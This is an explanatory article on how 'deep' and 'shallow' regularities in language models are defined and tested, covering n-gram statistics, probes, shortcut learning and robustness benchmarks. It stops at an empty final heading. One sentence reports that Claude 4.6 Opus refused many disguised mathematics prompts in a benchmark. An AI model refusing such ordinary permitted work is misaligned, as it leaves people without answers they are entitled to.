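# How deep and shallow regularities in language models are defined and tested

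## What do "deep" and "shallow" mean when said of a language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers write the procedure by which a model learns, but they don't specify what it learns, and researchers disagree about how to describe the result. Some hold that a model picks up an enormous number of facts about which words tend to go together, along with rules of thumb that work most of the time. Others hold that it also forms abstractions, and perhaps an internal model of the world that the text describes. "Shallow" and "deep" are the usual shorthand for these two positions. In a 2022 survey, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model that learns only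 from text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How a model predicts text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most English words are a single token, but the twelve German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers are split into 27 tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and it can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps. If it draws "all" first, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

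The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs through trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. It compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Any pattern in the text that helps with the prediction is a regularity. Regularities vary widely, and training rewards the right token whichever kind the model uses. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic or a memory of that sentence. Completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" requires knowing something about flowers, or about which words tend to appear near "roses".

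Three shorter stages follow, which use examples of instructions with suitable responses, judgements about which of two responses is better, and problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Training on checkable problems rewards correct answers, so the weights of a current model reflect more than the imitation of text, though the model still writes one token at a time.

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training data are drawn from, including how often each kind occurs. A question can be new to a model and still be ordinary for that distribution. For example, a sum may combine two numbers that never appeared together in training but closely resemble thousands of sums that did appear. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are out of distribution. Developers normally test a model on questions it has not seen, which guards against plain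 memorising but gives little evidence of how the model handles out-of-distribution inputs.

Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and each layer then adds something to every vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does this in two steps:

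h′ = h + A(h), then h″ = h′ + M(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer. A is attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and M is a small network that transforms each position on its own. The network computes the probabilities from the vectors that leave the last layer. All the numbers it computes along the way are activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input.

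One of the two main ways researchers study activations is to train a probe, a small and usually linear function that reads a chosen property off them. To look for grammatical tense, for example, they run the model on many sentences whose tense they know, record the activations, train the probe on them, and test it on other sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point and adds that a powerful probe may work out the property itself or memorise the labels. One safeguard is to give the probe a control task with random labels and see whether it learns those just as well.

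A researcher can go further by intervening, which means changing some activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, uses interventions to distinguish causal claims about how a network works from descriptions of what it contains.

### Three programs that add

A toy example shows why this is worth doing. Suppose three programmers each write a program to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible questions.

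The first program stores all 10,000 answers and looks them up.

The second program combines two rough rules. One rule uses a table of 100 entries to find the last digit of the answer, so 7 and 6 give 3. The other estimates the answer by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of five and looking up the total in a table of 441 entries (21 × 21, for 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100). The program then outputs the number nearest to the estimate that has the right last digit. For 37 + 46, the estimate is 35 + 45 = 80, the last digit is 3, and the nearest number to 80 that ends in 3 is 83. Neither rule is enough to add two numbers, but together they always give the right answer in this range. Rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4, and any other number with the same last digit is at least 6 away from it.

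The third program carries digits, as children learn to do at school. It adds 7 and 6 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8.

The three programs give the same answer to all 10,000 questions in the range, so they will get the same score on any test drawn from those questions. Only a less precise version would score differently. For example, if the second program rounded each number to the nearest ten, it would estimate 34 + 44 as 70 and output 68, because 68 is closer to 70 than 78 is.

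Three-digit sums do distinguish the programs. The first has no entry for 357 + 286. If the second treats every number above 100 as 100, it estimates 200 and outputs 203, which has the right last digit but is far too small. The third outputs the correct answer, 643. These results are good evidence of which sums each program can handle but weaker evidence of its method, because a table with a million entries would also output 643, and a carrying program written to stop after two columns would fail.

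So it helps to look inside the programs. Partway through 37 + 46, the third program holds a 1 in memory as the carry. If an investigator overwrites it with 0, the output becomes 73, as the hypothesis of a carry predicts. A probe would find a carry in the second program too, because the last digit of the first number minus the last digit of the answer is positive exactly when schoolbook addition would carry (here 7 − 3 = 4). But no step of the program uses that difference. If the investigator overwrites the stored 7 and 6 with 1 and 2 once the size estimate is in place, the probe reads "no carry", since 1 − 3 is negative, but the output is still 83. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states the general rule for networks that decoding a property leaves open whether the model uses it, and that intervention is the way to establish a functional role.

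A trained language model may well use none of these three methods to add, but the examiner's difficulty still applies. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical inputs and outputs can carry out very different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

### Four things the words describe

"Deep" and "shallow" have served for at least four different things, and the adding programs help to pull them apart.

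"Deep" and "shallow" sometimes describe patterns in the data. A file listing all 10,000 sums contains shallow facts, such as how often "83" follows "46 =", and a deeper one, that every line is a correct addition. Both hold whether or not anyone trains a model on the file. All three programs fit the file perfectly, so knowing what kind of pattern it contains is not enough to identify the program.

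A critic who calls a model shallow may instead mean that it succeeds only on a limited range of questions. The table stops at 99 + 99, while carrying works for numbers of any length. This is a claim about behaviour, and researchers can test it by asking the model new questions.

"Deep" and "shallow" can also describe the computation itself, which may be retrieval, a patchwork of rules, or a general procedure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) are concerned with the computation in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* when they observe that a look-up table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, and they hold that the heated debates are about how systems work rather than how accurate they are. But they also say that the often crucial question is whether good performance will continue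 outside the current tests, which is a question about reach. Questions about computation and reach are close enough that even careful writers move from one to the other without saying so.

In the last use, "deep" and "shallow" describe how a model's internal states relate to the things the text is about. If the sums come from a greengrocer's records, the carrying program has a general method for adding them, but nothing in it corresponds to the shop. Another program could keep a running count of the apples on the shelf and update it by looking up sums in the 10,000-entry table. Its computation is as shallow as possible and it can only add numbers up to 99, yet it holds a number that tracks the apples. Many researchers would call a larger-scale representation of this kind a world model. Mitchell notes that the term has no single agreed definition and reports a ranking by Jacob Andreas of MIT,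 which runs from a look-up table, through a static map and a clockwork model of the planets, to a simulator that can answer what-if questions.

Many disputes about language models shift from one of these uses to another. One argument is that a model can compute only statistics of tokens because it is trained on nothing else. The carrying program is a counterexample, since it fits the file of sums as well as the table does. The nature of the data does not settle whether training would arrive at such a program. Another argument is that a model that fails on unfamiliar inputs has no real procedure. The carrying program that stops after two columns is a counterexample, since it fails on longer sums but still follows a procedure.

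Enthusiasts make a similar mistake in the other direction when they find a map of some part of the world in a model's activations and conclude that the model has done something deep. Li and colleagues reply that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so the map may have been in the data from the start. They also think many networks may combine a partial world model with heuristics, meaning simple rules that work in a limited range of cases. If so, calling a network "deep" or "shallow" will mislead even when everyone agrees on what the word describes. They wrote the paper because they had watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

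### Where the vocabulary came from

Part of the confusion comes from earlier research on images, where the contrast took shape with Jo and Bengio's *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard networks for recognising pictures. They did extremely well on unseen test images, yet made confident mistakes after alterations that hardly trouble a human viewer. Jo and Bengio asked how networks that had not learned high-level concepts could do so well, and answered that a network can generalise in two ways. It can capture the abstractions in a dataset, or it can rely on superficial cues that the training and test images happen to share. To tell these apart, they filtered images so that the statistics of the picture changed but a person could still recognise the object.

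Their hypothesis already combined three claims: that the cues lie in the image statistics, that success based on them is narrow, and that the network has learned no concepts. They did avoid confusing their sense of depth with the one in "deep learning", which refers to the number of layers. They varied that number separately, so a network with many layers could still be shallow in their sense.

Research on images continued to use this vocabulary, sometimes in a milder form. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) credits the success of such networks partly to abstraction and partly to surface regularities, so the contrast becomes a matter of how much each contributes.

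Research on language models contrasted surface regularities with a world model, rather than with abstract concepts as Jo and Bengio had, and the emphasis moved from how widely a network succeeds to what its internal states represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether language models just memorise "surface statistics" or rely on internal representations of the process that generates the text. By surface statistics they meant a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of that process. They tested a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and looked inside it for a representation of the board, which served as the "world".

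Kenneth Li, the lead researcher, put the contrast in the title of a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, which explains the method through a parable. A crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello, calling out their moves. It cannot see the board, but after many visits it starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. It might be combining habits of the game, such as common openings, or it might be keeping track of the position, and the friends cannot tell which from its calls alone. Then one of them finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current game. This corresponds to a successful probe. The friend secretly rearranges the seeds, which corresponds to the intervention, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow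 relies on more than surface statistics. It may still have no idea what makes a move good or why anyone plays, and Li does not say whether it understands.

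## What is a surface statistic, and how much of a model's output do such statistics explain?

Li's conclusion that the crow relies on more than surface statistics is hard to assess without a definition of the term. A workable definition is any count-based fact about which tokens or words occur together that a program can compute from text without any information about what the text describes. Researchers have mostly used counts of what follows a given run of words and measures of how similar a word is to the words around it.

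### Counting what comes next

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. The method goes back to Claude Shannon, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the formula. If h is the run of preceding words and w is a candidate for the next one, then

P(w | h) = C(h w) / C(h)

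where C(h) is the number of times h occurs in the training text and C(h w) is the number of times it occurs with w straight after it. Given "London is the biggest city in", a 3-gram model sees only "city in", so it has no reason to prefer England to France. Longer runs would help, but the textbook puts the practical limit at n = 4 or 5, because most longer runs never occur even in a very large body of text.

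Unseen runs are a problem even when n is small, and the usual remedy is to back off to a shorter run. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) describes a simple version called stupid backoff. If w has followed h at least once, its score is the ratio above. Otherwise the program drops the first word of h, looks up the score for the shorter run and multiplies it by 0.4. It repeats this as needed, and if no words of h are left, it uses the overall frequency of w.

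Here is an example with invented counts. Suppose "sat on the" occurs 40 times in some text, 10 of them before "chair" and none before "moon" or "accordion". "On the" occurs 2,000 times, 20 of them before "moon" and none before "accordion". "The" occurs 50,000 times, 5 of them before "accordion". The scores after "sat on the" are:

- chair: 10/40 = 0.25
- moon: 0.4 × 20/2,000 = 0.004
- accordion: 0.4 × 0.4 × 5/50,000 = 0.000016

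These are scores rather than true probabilities, because the scores of the words that did follow "sat on the" already add up to 1, and any score for "moon" takes the total above 1.

*Infini-gram* (2024), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, removes the limit on n. Their program finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in 5 trillion tokens of text and predicts the next token from what followed it there. This lookup is right 47% of the time on ordinary text, so we should expect a language model to agree with an n-gram model often.

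### Counting neighbours

A table of n-grams doesn't connect "bee" with "hive" unless the two words happen to fall within the same short run. Similarity measures do, by giving each word a list of numbers that reflects which other words occur near it. In the crudest version the numbers are the counts themselves. Suppose "bee" occurs near "honey" 8 times and near "engine" once, "hive" 6 times and once, and "car" once and 9 times. The standard way to compare two such lists, a and b, is their cosine:

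cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists are in proportion and 0 when they have nothing in common. It is 1.00 for "bee" and "hive" and 0.23 for "bee" and "car". Instead of counting, practical systems such as fastText learn the numbers by training to predict words from their neighbours or the neighbours from the word. The result is still a surface statistic, because it comes entirely from which words occur together. Even so, such statistics contain a surprising amount of information about geography.

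### Fitting rules to a model's predictions

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much of a language model's output n-grams can account for. Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters (weights) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. He then built rules from the training data. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, deletes it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then predicts the next token based on what followed the resulting pattern in the training data.

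For example, one unseen story contained the words "Roxy loved to climb". For the word after "loved to", the closest rule matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". Both the rule and the model incorrectly predicted "play". Across unseen text, the closest rule had the same top prediction as the model for 79% of tokens on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

The word "closest" matters a great deal here. For every single token, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities with those from as many as 378 rules and kept the best match. The procedure needs the model's output in order to choose the rule that is supposed to account for that output. His own comparisons help to show how much this flatters the fit:

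| How the rule is chosen | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest recent run seen in training | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The best length of run, chosen for each token | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The best of up to 378 rules, chosen for each token | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The top two rows use the same n-grams, so choosing the length after seeing the answer adds almost nine percentage points. The further change in the bottom row is harder to interpret because the extra rules are more flexible and also give the procedure more chances to find a match.

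Nguyen acknowledges that a set of trivial rules, one for each token in the vocabulary, would match the model's top prediction every time. To rule out a trivial match of this kind, he also compared the rules' probabilities with the model's. The largest difference for any one token averaged 0.56 for rules that use one token of context and 0.17 for rules that use seven, so the longer rules do follow the model more closely. But he calls the result a description and not an explanation, because it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. He also thought the best models of the time clearly went well beyond n-gram rules, and gave the example of writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

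### Three predictors and 1,418 checkpoints

A more demanding test uses one formula for every word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) applies such a formula to 1,418 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. Most came from Pythia, a family of openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Others came from two sizes of GPT-2 and from 18 small models trained for the study, some of which use the Mamba or RWKV design instead of the transformer. The test words came from web sentences that appear in none of the training data.

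For each checkpoint they fitted

log P(w) ≈ a + b₁ log P₁(w) + b₂ log P₅(w | h) + b₃ sim(w, context)

Here P is the model's probability for the word, P₁ is the word's overall frequency and P₅ is its 5-gram score with stupid backoff. The last term is the cosine between the word's fastText vector and the average vector of the words before it. A 2020 experiment that the paper cites gave some reason to include similarity. Putting "airplane" in front of "I want to become a ___" made an older model, BERT, more likely to fill the gap with "pilot". The four numbers a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for all words, so the formula can't be adjusted after the fact to suit each word. It fitted held-out words almost exactly as well as the words used to fit it.

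Every model went through the same phases in training. At first, the weight on word frequency rose sharply and the weight on similarity rose with it, while 5-grams contributed nothing. Then the weight on frequency fell and the weight on 5-grams rose. Finally, all the weights began to settle.

The three predictors explain the most variance at the end of the opening phase, when predictions depend most heavily on how common each word is. They explain between 86% and 98% of it at that point, depending on the model, and the paper's headline figure is the top of that range. The share explained then falls sharply, and levels off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters. It falls furthest in the largest models, where the predictors still explain at least half of the variance.

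Half of the variance is a lot for such a simple formula to explain. The variance here is the spread in log-probabilities from one word to another, and much of that spread is the difference between common and rare words, so the figure doesn't imply that the formula would choose the right word half of the time. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest Pythia models were already ahead on standard benchmarks when their fit fell the most. They take this as a sign that these models had begun to use more complex cues.

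### The order of learning

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models on nonsense text generated from n-gram models of the training data. The 1-gram text contains each token in the right proportion but in random order, the 2-gram text also matches the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, and so on up to runs of four. A network that has learned only token frequencies should do as well as possible on the 1-gram text. Once it starts to use pairs, it should do worse on that text, where pairs occur only by chance.

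Performance on the 1-gram text peaked first and performance on the 2-gram text shortly afterwards, both within about the first 256 training steps. Both then got worse until about step 1,000, when they began to improve again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second improvement to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text currently being read. Later checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model predicted the nonsense text better the more of it they had read, which fits that explanation, although the evidence is only correlational.

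In the same paper, Belrose and colleagues prove that if each token is written as a string of 0s and 1s, n-gram frequencies are the same thing as the moments of those strings, meaning averages of single entries, of products of two entries, and so on. Learning word frequencies before word pairs is therefore the textual counterpart of learning average colours before the correlations between pixels, as image networks did in earlier work.

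Nguyen found a similar pattern using his rules. Late in training, his model moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context, while it kept getting closer to rules with six or seven. Three methods therefore agree that a model first fits the simplest statistics and later departs from them, at least in part, and this order is about as well established as anything in this area.

### From fit to mechanism

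Any good predictor of text will agree with n-gram counts to a considerable extent, however it works, because a word that has often followed a phrase will probably follow it again. A model whose predictions resemble n-gram predictions therefore may not be computing n-grams.

Surface statistics also help predict how long people look at words when they read. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) used recordings of people's eye movements, including those of 470 people reading short passages. Reading times were more closely related to a word's frequency and 2-gram probability than to its probability under longer n-grams. The language models that best predicted reading times were those whose predictions were most similar to n-gram predictions. Michaelov and Levy explicitly don't conclude that people lack more complex knowledge of how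 words are related, and it would be odd to conclude this about a language model from the same kind of correlation.

Evidence about mechanism has to come from inside the network, and some exists for 2-grams. Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies small sets of parameters in transformers that are both necessary and sufficient for 2-gram predictions. Michaelov and colleagues report that these circuits persist to the end of training, though they become less effective and less distinct. So a language model contains something like an n-gram model, but these findings don't show how much else it contains.

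A rule can also have a high average agreement with a model while failing on the tokens that matter most. Suppose a model writes a solution to a maths problem in 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine phrasing and 5 are the digits that matter. A rule that predicts all the phrasing but none of the digits agrees with the model 95% of the time, yet it cannot solve the problem. Ordinary text has many easy tokens, so an average like 79% is weak evidence of how well a rule predicts the hard ones.

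Magnusson and colleagues roughly measured this difference by feeding n-gram counts directly into models with up to 1 billion parameters. On general text, the counts helped as much as 46–89% more computing power would have. On the reference answers to 74 sets of test questions, they helped as much as 6–56% more computing power would have. The ranges overlap, but counts seem to help more with general text than with answering questions.

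The models in these studies have at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and were trained only to predict text. Newer results suggest that surface statistics fit models' output less well as models grow. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia models' predictions with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences. The correlation between the models' predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. For people's answers, it was about 0.18. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top five predictions of a 160-million-parameter model include "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. Those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model include "colony" and what look like the beginnings of "hive"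 and "wasp".

If the trend continues, surface statistics could explain less of today's models' output than the "at least half" that Michaelov and colleagues found. But this is an extrapolation, and the later stages of training might raise or lower the share.

Studies of models after those later stages of training have mostly measured how many of the word sequences in a model's output are new. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most sequences of five or more words were new, while pairs and triples were new less often than in human writing. Later training has had conflicting effects. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), a measure of originality based on exact matches with web text fell by 30% on average after training on human preferences. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), the instruction-trained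 version of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, used more original n-grams than the base version on all three tasks. Novelty doesn't show how much of the output surface statistics explain, because even a 3-gram model constantly produces new seven-word sequences by stringing familiar triples together.

### "It is only a Markov chain"

Whether a language model is a Markov chain depends on what counts as its state. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. An n-gram model, for example, is a Markov chain whose state is the last n − 1 words. Calling a language model "only a Markov chain" is a familiar way to dismiss it, similar in spirit to calling it a "stochastic parrot".

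If the state is the last few words, the claim is false. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well several models predict text as the context grows. If only the last R characters mattered, predictions would stop improving once the context was longer than R. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens, or about 20 characters, but on web text the predictions of OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B were still improving at around 10,000 characters. On poetry, they seemed to level off. The long-range improvement came late in training, well after the models had become good at using short contexts.

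This disproves the short-context claim but doesn't show that the models do anything deep. Some of the gain could come from identifying the topic more and more precisely, which a measure of word similarity can partly do.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that every language model is a Markov chain if the state is everything the model can see at once, called its context window. Each possible text that fits in the window is a state. Writing a token moves the model to the state with that token added, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. With two possible tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 10^9632 possible moves between states, and its training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens. No one could fill in a table of that size by counting, since almost every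 state is a text that has never existed. The network has to work out the probabilities for those states in some other way, which the Markov description doesn't explain.

All three programs that add, including the one that carries, would also qualify as Markov chains if they printed their answers one character at a time, because the text so far would determine the next character.

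## What is a shortcut, and how far can pattern matching go?

The Markov description does not help predict which questions a model will get wrong, so researchers often look for shortcuts, which are rules that do well on the usual test data but fail when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) arrived at this definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by sorting the rules a network could learn by how widely they work. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others fit only the training data. A shortcut also works on new examples from the training distribution but fails on examples that differ from them systematically. The intended solution works on both kinds of new example.

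Their example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow this pattern. When position no longer indicates the shape, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

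At least three rules fit the original pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The pixel-counting rule would fail a test that varies the size of the shapes, but the position rule would pass. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone wanted to sort the pictures by position, shape would be the shortcut.

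So the claim that a model uses a shortcut is incomplete until someone specifies the task and the change of conditions. For example, the adding program that combines a last digit with a rough estimate is a shortcut if the task is to add numbers of any length, but not if it is used in a shop that never needs to add more than two prices, neither above 99.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

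### The word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The second method is a shortcut, and it gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

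They had good reason to expect models to learn this rule. MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has about 393,000 sentence pairs, of which 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, and a model could handle these by learning another crude rule about words like "not".

Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Word overlap, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On the HANS pairs that tested word overlap itself, it scored 95% where the rule was right and 16% where the rule was wrong. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the 16% suggests that BERT was following the rule. For pairs such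 as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", its accuracy was 0%.

People also make mistakes on HANS, but of a different kind. Participants recruited online got 76% right overall and scored almost the same whether or not the implication held.

The cause was mostly the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the original amount, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

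This fix generalized only partly. In one experiment, the implication failed in all the added pairs with passive sentences. BERT then gave the wrong answer on every passive pair where the implication holds, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

These results are dated, because BERT learned the task from one narrow dataset and current models learn from far more varied text. The reasoning behind HANS is still useful. If a researcher can state a suspected rule and find inputs where it gives the wrong answer, the pattern of errors is much more informative than a low average score. However, that pattern is evidence about behaviour and doesn't show whether a network's neurons contain such rules.

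### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

HANS works only if a researcher has guessed the rule in advance. Another approach is to change a familiar task so that the old answers no longer apply but the method still does. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in bases other than ten, write Python programs as if lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

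In base 9, the digits stop at 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 36, we add 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 64, instead of 63 as in base 10. A program that carries digits can do this if we change one number, the base, but a table of base-10 sums would not help.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, two-digit sums in five bases and asked it to think step by step. They then repeated the test with 16 worked examples in front of each question. GPT-4 got the following percentages right:

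| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misreading the instructions can't explain most of the gap, because when GPT-4 was asked in a separate check for the number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. The programming results were similar. On problems where list numbering matters, single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time in ordinary Python and 40.5% in the altered version.

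On longer sums of four-digit numbers, with no worked examples, accuracy was still 83.4% in base 10 but fell to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because extra difficulty lowers accuracy less when a model has memorised the answers.

But some altered tasks may just be harder than the originals. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. People might also do worse at first, although the researchers expect people would manage with enough time.

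The worked examples raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing its weights, so much of what it needed for base-9 addition must already have been in the network in some form. Wu and colleagues also found that on most tasks the models did better than chance even in the altered version, and that models that were better at the usual version tended to be better at the altered one. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

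Researchers have had the same argument about analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models can solve many analogy problems without examples. Two commentaries challenged this finding with problems based on a scrambled alphabet, which are less likely to resemble anything in the training data. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu responded with evidence that language models can solve the scrambled versions too.

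### New numbers in old problems

A milder change keeps the task and replaces the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from the popular GSM8K dataset into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that works out the answers should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions of the problems. For 21 of them, the score on the originals was towards the high end of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The authors suggest that some models may have seen the original problems in training. GPT-4o's drop, however, was negligible.

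The same paper also tested problems with added remarks that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the scores of all the models, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem before the question helped some models but not others.

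Mirzadeh and colleagues take all this to suggest that the models match patterns rather than reason formally. They use "pattern matching" loosely, to mean lining up a question with similar questions and solution steps from the training data.

The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that part of the study with 20 of the original models, all openly available and under 30 billion parameters. A hard problem tends to be hard in all its versions, so the analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, even without correcting for testing 20 models at once.

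Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which the 2024 study had denied. After they adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only four models. For phi-2, another small Microsoft model, the difference disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its errors apparently came from calculating rather than from working out what to calculate. They think that only two models relied purely on learned patterns.

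Their analysis doesn't show that the other models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of several percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The analysis also didn't cover the irrelevant remarks, so the kiwi result still stands for the models of 2024.

The strongest models of 2026 handle most changes of this kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that changes in format and wording have little effect on the stronger models. Distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model already included in the 2024 study.

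The best models give a similar result on harder problems with stranger changes, but others do not. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two problems. Each prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, so its results reveal little about its mathematical ability. Openly available reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

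A model can fail a disguised problem because undoing the disguise is extra work, even if it isn't using a shortcut. Golikov and colleagues also gave the open models several ordinary problems in a row, and accuracy on the last one fell as the number of earlier problems grew. Some of the drop in accuracy on disguised problems may therefore come from the amount of text a model has to work through before answering.

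Logic problems remain a weak point for at least some reasoning models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses 2-SAT problems, which ask whether a list of conditions of the form "this or that" can all be true together. Reordering the conditions or adding padding sharply changed the models' performance, even though neither affects the correct answer. Models also sometimes answered correctly that the conditions could all be true but couldn't find values that made them true.

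### Probable answers

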